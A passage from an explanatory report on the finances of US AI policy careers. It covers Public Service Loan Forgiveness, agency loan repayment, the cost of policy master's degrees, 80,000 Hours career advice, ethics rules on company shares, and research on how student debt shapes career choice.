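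PSLF helps most in jobs that pay little for a long time, which include many in Congress. A graduate who owes $65,000 and stays at GS-9 for all ten years would pay $51,600, have about $56,400 forgiven and save $41,000. That person would also earn about $364,000 less over the decade than the one who reached GS-13, so PSLF makes up for only a small part of the lost pay.

The lawyer's saving of $9,200 a year is after tax. The mid-career gap between the salaries of a GS-13 employee and the Google DeepMind governance manager was roughly $45,000 a year after tax, so PSLF would cover about a fifth of a gap that size. Pay raises would reduce the saving, because the RAP income bands do not rise with inflation. If the whole pay table rose by 2% a year, the lawyer would save about $79,000 in total.

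### Leaving for a lab after four years

Suppose the lawyer leaves for an AI company after four years. The debt is still $147,600, since the payments have barely covered the interest. Repaying it over the next six years would bring the total paid to about $225,500, $6,400 more than under standard repayment from the start. The policy graduate loses only about $1,500 by leaving at the same point and repaying over six years, because staying would not have led to any forgiveness.

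PSLF also gives the lawyer a stronger reason to stay over time. At the start it is worth $9,200 a year. After four years, staying for the remaining six saves about $98,700, or $16,500 a year. After eight years, the lawyer can stay two more, pay another $30,500 and have the rest forgiven, or leave and repay $136,300. Each of the last two years is worth about $53,000 after tax, more than the $45,000 gap. A lawyer with this much debt who wants to try working at a company would do better to leave very early or wait until the loan is forgiven.

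Someone who leaves after four years keeps credit for 48 payments and can finish the other 72 after returning to public service. But a high company salary means large RAP payments in the meantime, which reduce the balance left to forgive.

### Risks

When borrowers first became eligible for forgiveness under PSLF in late 2017, the Education Department rejected about 99% of applications, often because people had the wrong loans or too few qualifying payments. Results have since improved greatly. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Service Loan Forgiveness* (2026) reports that about 1.254 million borrowers had received $93.4 billion in forgiveness under PSLF and related programmes by April 2026, an average of roughly $74,500 each. These figures do not show the current approval rate.

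Delays remain a problem. The litigation over SAVE suspended payments for about 7 million borrowers from summer 2024, and those months did not automatically count toward PSLF. Borrowers can ask to "buy back" the months by paying what they would have owed, but more than 70,000 requests were pending in autumn 2025, according to the Department's court filings. The Department changed the buyback formula in March 2026 (Tate Esq, 2026). Borrowers who certify their employment every year and keep payment records will find mistakes long before the 120th payment.

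The Trump administration has also tried to narrow which employers qualify. A rule published in October 2025 would have let the Secretary of Education disqualify any employer with a "substantial illegal purpose". It covered six kinds of conduct, including aiding violations of immigration law, supporting terrorism and a pattern of aiding illegal discrimination. Disqualification would have lasted up to ten years. Staff would have kept credit for earlier payments but earned no more credit until they changed jobs.

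On 30 June 2026, the day before the rule was due to take effect, federal courts in Massachusetts and Washington struck it down. The Washington court held that the Secretary could not "pick and choose" among 501(c)(3) organisations. The Massachusetts court also found that the rule violated the First Amendment, according to Orrick's *District court vacates final rule restricting Public Service Loan Forgiveness eligibility* (2026).

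The government appealed both decisions on 27 August (Farrington, 2026, *Education Department Appeals Court Rulings That Struck Down PSLF Employer Rule*), and rulings are possible in 2027. The Massachusetts decision stays in force during the appeal (Walter, 2026). Even if the government wins, a think tank that works only on AI would be an unlikely target. Universities, city governments and nonprofits that also work on immigration or diversity would face more risk.

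### Loan repayment by agencies and Congress

Federal agencies can repay up to $10,000 a year of an employee's student loans. In return, the employee must agree to stay for at least three years and usually has to pay the money back if they leave early. The Office of Personnel Management sets rules for these agreements. The House and Senate run their own programmes, in which the employing office decides who gets help and employees usually commit to one year.

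For the policy graduate, this benefit is worth far more than PSLF. An agency that paid $10,000 a year for three years would remove $30,000 of the $65,000 debt, plus the interest on it. The lawyer would gain much less from extra payments towards the principal, because PSLF would eventually cancel that debt. The agency's money would help the lawyer more if it could cover the required monthly payments instead. The regulation lets borrowers on income-driven plans prepay up to their next annual income review and still get credit for each month, so $10,000 could cover most or all of a year's payments.

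## What career advisers say and what studies of career choice found

Career advisers in AI policy write far more about influence than about money. Much of their advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers that do a lot of good, and from writers connected with effective altruism, the movement it belongs to. These advisers rely mostly on interviews with officials and policy staff rather than on studies that track careers, so their advice is informed opinion.

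### Where to start

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), revised in 2023, mentions pay only briefly, warning that government jobs pay substantially less than corporate ones. At that time 80,000 Hours recommended taking a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, for reasons other than salary. It expected the companies to matter more than the government to AI development in the near term, and thought each senior person at the companies would have more influence because there were fewer of them. It also thought company staff would learn more about AI, need to spend less time on unrelated issues to get promoted, and find it fairly easy to move into government later.

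In November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* recommended five kinds of workplace: the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. It did not compare them with AI companies. It advised newcomers to put career capital (the skills, credentials and contacts that lead to later jobs) first, even if their first job has nothing to do with AI. The guide's only points about money were that entry-level congressional jobs pay badly and that some fellowships pay the salary instead.

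80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review, advises most people against starting in a junior civil service job because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. People who already have relevant experience outside government are an exception. The review warns about long hours, low job security and burnout, but doesn't discuss salaries or student debt.

Federal promotion rules support the point about time. Going from GS-9 to GS-15 takes five promotions and at least five years, while 80,000 Hours thinks a strong congressional staffer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three. But the typical House staff assistant earned roughly $15,000 less in 2023 than a GS-9 in Washington earns in 2026. Some junior staffers wait tables or tutor to cover their living costs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*. A graduate with large loan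 payments may not be able to follow the advice.

Advisers to lawyers compare salaries more directly. According to Northeastern Law Magazine's *Uncle Sam Wants New Lawyers. Is The Feeling Mutual?*, federal pay has been far below pay at large law firms but often above pay at nonprofits.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a free advice site, Emerging Tech Policy Careers, which 80,000 Hours recommends for practical guidance. *Additional resources on US policy careers* (Masley, 2025) lists the site's guides to fellowships, Congress, think tanks, graduate school and individual agencies. None of the listed guides is specifically about pay or student debt.

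### Paying for a policy degree

*US Policy Master's Degrees*, a two-part guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a master's to most people who want a policy career. Agencies and think tanks often require one for senior jobs, while Congress puts less weight on the degree. People commonly move between agencies, Congress, think tanks and lobbying, so having only a bachelor's can rule out some later jobs.

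The guide suggests working for one to three years before graduate school, to avoid paying for the wrong degree. 80,000 Hours recommends getting the degree before joining the executive branch, to start at a higher level. Someone who follows both recommendations would first work in Congress or at a think tank, then get the degree, then join an agency.

Federal pay alone is a weak reason to get a master's degree. A college graduate who starts at GS-5 on a career ladder can reach GS-9 after two years, about when a classmate would finish a master's and enter at the same grade. To justify its cost, the degree has to improve the chances of being hired and promoted.

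A policy master's degree can be expensive. The funding half of *US Policy Master's Degrees* lists the 2023–24 sticker prices below. The last column shows how much of the tuition exceeds the new $41,000 federal loan limit for a two-year master's.

| Degree | Total tuition | Above the federal loan limit |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia, international affairs | $131,100 | $90,100 |
| Johns Hopkins, international relations | $119,900 | $78,900 |
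| Stanford, international policy | $117,500 | $76,500 |
| Harvard, public policy | $115,300 | $74,300 |
| Georgetown, security studies | $88,300 | $47,300 |
| George Washington, security policy studies | $79,800 | $38,800 |
| American, public administration | $75,000 | $34,000 |
| Princeton, public affairs; Yale, global affairs | $0 | $0 |

Many students pay less than this. At least six people admitted to Georgetown's security studies programme negotiated further discounts of 12.5% to 15% of tuition, often by showing the school competing offers. More than 80% of students on that programme work or intern while they study, because all its classes are in the evening. Harvard's public policy students can rarely work full time, so the real difference in cost is larger than the difference in tuition.

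Advisers disagree about how much to pay for a famous school's name. The guide recommends giving serious weight to a school's reputation and network when considering its price. Chris Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago's policy school, would usually choose the elite school that offers the most funding, and doesn't think even Harvard's name is worth $50,000 to $100,000 of debt. The new loan limits strengthen his case, since students must now cover more of the cost with savings or private loans.

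A funded PhD avoids tuition but takes much longer. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Know Before You Go* (2026) describes Brian, who can choose between a two-year public policy master's at $52,000 a year with no aid and a five-year political science PhD with free tuition and a $25,000 annual stipend. If Brian took the master's and then rose from GS-9 to GS-12 in Washington over the next three years, his salary minus tuition would total about $154,000 after five years, before tax and interest, compared with $125,000 in stipends from the PhD. The totals are fairly close, but he would already be at GS-12 with the master's, whereas he would enter at GS-11 with the PhD. 80,000 Hours generally advises against PhDs for policy careers because they can take six years or more.

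### Loan advice that is out of date

The funding guide tells students to look first at Direct and Grad PLUS loans. Congress has since ended Grad PLUS for new borrowers. Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy says this could make it harder to recruit workers in some fields (*What the End of Grad PLUS Federal Loans Could Mean*). Third Way's *Financing Graduate Training for the Next Generation* plays down the effect, since only 16% of graduate students used Grad PLUS and the new loan limits still cover many master's degrees. However, the new limits don't cover full tuition at any of the seven fee-charging programmes in the table.

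Private loans may not fill the shortfall. Insight Into Academia's *A Crisis in Graduate Student Funding* (2026) cites a Philadelphia Federal Reserve estimate that 28% of graduate and professional students had borrowed more than the new limits allow, and that 40% of these students might not get a private loan without a cosigner.

The guide's warning about PSLF is also out of date. It puts the success rate at less than 3%, based on 6,493 eligible applications out of 227,382. Far more borrowers have since had loans forgiven, and Brookings' *The past, present, and future of the Public Service Loan Forgiveness program* attributes the increase after 2022 to better administration and to credit for months when the government paused payments during the pandemic. The guide's conclusion that nobody should choose a degree assuming PSLF will pay for it still holds, but now because new policy graduates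 who win steady promotions will probably have little left to forgive.

### Low pay and competition

80,000 Hours argues that low government pay helps people willing to accept it. Many able candidates prefer the money and freedom of industry, so a government job should attract less competition than an equally influential job at a company.

The evidence for this is mixed. Senior government staff told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to find people with AI expertise, but so did senior staff at AI companies, which pay much more. A general shortage of experts would explain both. Prestige also attracts applicants when pay does not. 80,000 Hours describes think tank posts as usually very competitive and White House posts as among the hardest to get. Its argument is most convincing for agency jobs that need technical or legal expertise, where the pay gap is large and the job title carries little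 prestige.

Low pay also drives out people who have already joined. Roll Call reported in February 2026 that many people worry about a brain drain weakening Congress. Turnover opens jobs for those who stay, so it partly supports 80,000 Hours' case. But the people who can afford to stay aren't always the most committed or capable. Some have no debt, or have a partner or parents who can help with rent.

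### Working at a company first

Someone who joins an AI company first can save money and enter government later. By saving the whole mid-career pay gap of $45,000 a year after tax, they would need less than a year and a half to save the $65,000 that the policy graduate in the loan example owes. Company experience can also qualify them for a higher federal grade.

Few new graduates have this choice, though, since the governance manager's job behind that $45,000 figure requires seven years' experience. Delay is also risky because policy often changes suddenly after a crisis or scandal, and people who already have expertise and contacts are best placed to respond. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who expects the most important AI decisions within three to five years to choose jobs that involve AI early. Four years at a company could use up most of that time, and would delay loan forgiveness for a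 borrower who needs PSLF.

Years in a policy job at a company can still be useful, since the work involves AI and the 2026 review counts work at AI companies as a useful credential. The greater risk is that the person never leaves. Rent and family spending tend to rise with salary, and shares that vest over several years give staff a reason to postpone the move. When 80,000 Hours judged that the transition would be easy, it was considering hiring, not whether people would still want to take the pay cut. Someone who plans to move could guard against staying too long by spending no more than a government salary from the start and setting a leaving date.

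### Donating the difference

A person could also stay at the company and give the extra money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. The Google DeepMind governance manager in the mid-career comparison could live on the GS-13's take-home pay and donate about $62,000 a year, counting the tax deduction for charitable gifts. That would cover nearly half the salary of a think tank researcher earning $130,000.

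80,000 Hours thinks government work can usually do more. It argues that nearly everyone wants more money but fewer people compete to influence public budgets, so each government job should carry influence over more money. Its interviewees described individual congressional staffers who had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million. One senior official thought that adding $100 million to excellent government programmes was worth about as much as moving $50 million to similar programmes outside government. If so, a staffer would need about a 1 in 800 chance each year of securing such an increase to match the $62,000 donation.

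These stories probably overstate what most staff achieve. They concern appropriations committees, which decide agency budgets and employ few AI policy specialists, and another staffer might have secured the same funding. 80,000 Hours expects the median person in AI policy to have little social impact, though it thinks a few people have so much that the average is high. A donation is a safer way to do some good. The government job is the better choice for someone with a realistic path to significant authority, or with skills an agency can't easily hire.

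### Company shares and later policy work

People who move from an AI company into government may own shares whose value depends on the rules they help write. Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to work on a particular matter that would affect their finances, with exemptions for small holdings of publicly traded stock. An official with larger holdings must sell, get a waiver or stay out of the matter. Staying out could defeat the purpose of the move, because the agency may have hired the person to do that work. The law does not cover congressional staff, who follow the ethics rules of their chambers.

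Selling the shares removes the direct financial interest but leaves friendships, habits of thought and the hope of being hired again. That hope also affects people who have never owned company stock. 80,000 Hours cites research finding that lobbyists who used to work for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average when that senator left office. Their contacts were evidently worth a lot to employers, which gives current staff a reason to stay on good terms with companies that might hire them. Some lobbying firms have also paid six-figure bonuses to employees who were about to join the staff of congressional leaders.

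Keeping former company staff out of government would also have a drawback, because few other people know how AI developers train and test their systems. Someone who expects to move from a company into government can limit conflicts of interest by asking an ethics office early which holdings would be disqualifying, and by selling vested shares before applying. Shares in private companies are the hardest to deal with, because the holder may not be able to sell them in time.

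### Whether debt changes career choices

The best studies of debt and career choice covered lawyers, schoolteachers and graduates of a selective university, but none covered AI policy staff.

Erica Field's *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (2009) examined a lottery at New York University's law school that assigned students interested in public interest law to one of two aid packages. In the first, the school paid their tuition, but they had to pay the money back if they took other kinds of work. In the second, they took out loans, which the school repaid for them if they went into public interest law. Students with the tuition package were about a third more likely to take a first job in public interest law, even though the two packages had the same monetary value and a student who cared only about money should have made the same career choice under either. When the school announced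 the lottery results before enrolment, students offered the tuition package were also about twice as likely to enrol.

Field's result suggests that many people dislike owing money even when someone else will probably repay it. PSLF works like the second package, because borrowers carry the debt for ten years before the government cancels it. A scholarship of the same value might therefore bring more people into public service than PSLF does. The study covered one elite law school and students who already leaned towards public interest work, and its main career result concerns first jobs. The difference in enrolment also makes that result harder to interpret, because the two groups of graduates may have differed in other ways.

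Jesse Rothstein and Cecilia Rouse, in *Constrained after College* (2011), studied a highly selective university that replaced the loans in its undergraduate aid packages with grants in the early 2000s. They compared the change in career choices among students who received aid with the change among those who did not. Each additional $10,000 of debt raised starting salaries by about $2,000 and reduced the chance of a job in government, education or a nonprofit by about five to six percentage points. These graduates had much smaller debts than many master's students, so it would be a mistake to scale the effect up to $65,000 of debt.

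Field's lottery suggests that the effect comes from a dislike of debt itself. Rothstein and Rouse, however, found that graduates with more debt gave less to their old university and more often broke pledges to donate, which suggests that they were short of cash. If policy graduates today are short of cash, income-driven repayment should help, because it cuts a GS-9's first-year payments on $65,000 of debt by more than half compared with a ten-year schedule. It would help much less if their problem is instead a dislike of debt itself.

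Forgiveness programmes may affect job choice less than you would expect from their value. *The Value of Student Debt Relief and the Role of Administrative Barriers* (Brian Jacob, Damon Jones and Benjamin Keys, 2023) examined a federal programme that forgives up to $17,500 for teachers who spend five years in schools serving low-income students. Eligibility did not noticeably change where teachers worked. Public Service Loan Forgiveness (PSLF) can be worth much more, but it takes ten years instead of five.

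The effect of PSLF itself is harder to measure because Congress opened it to government and nonprofit workers nationwide at once, which left no obvious comparison group. People who chose jobs while the Education Department was rejecting nearly all applications also had little reason to count on forgiveness. Someone choosing a job in 2026 has more reason to expect it, so PSLF may influence careers more now, particularly among lawyers and others with six-figure federal student debt.
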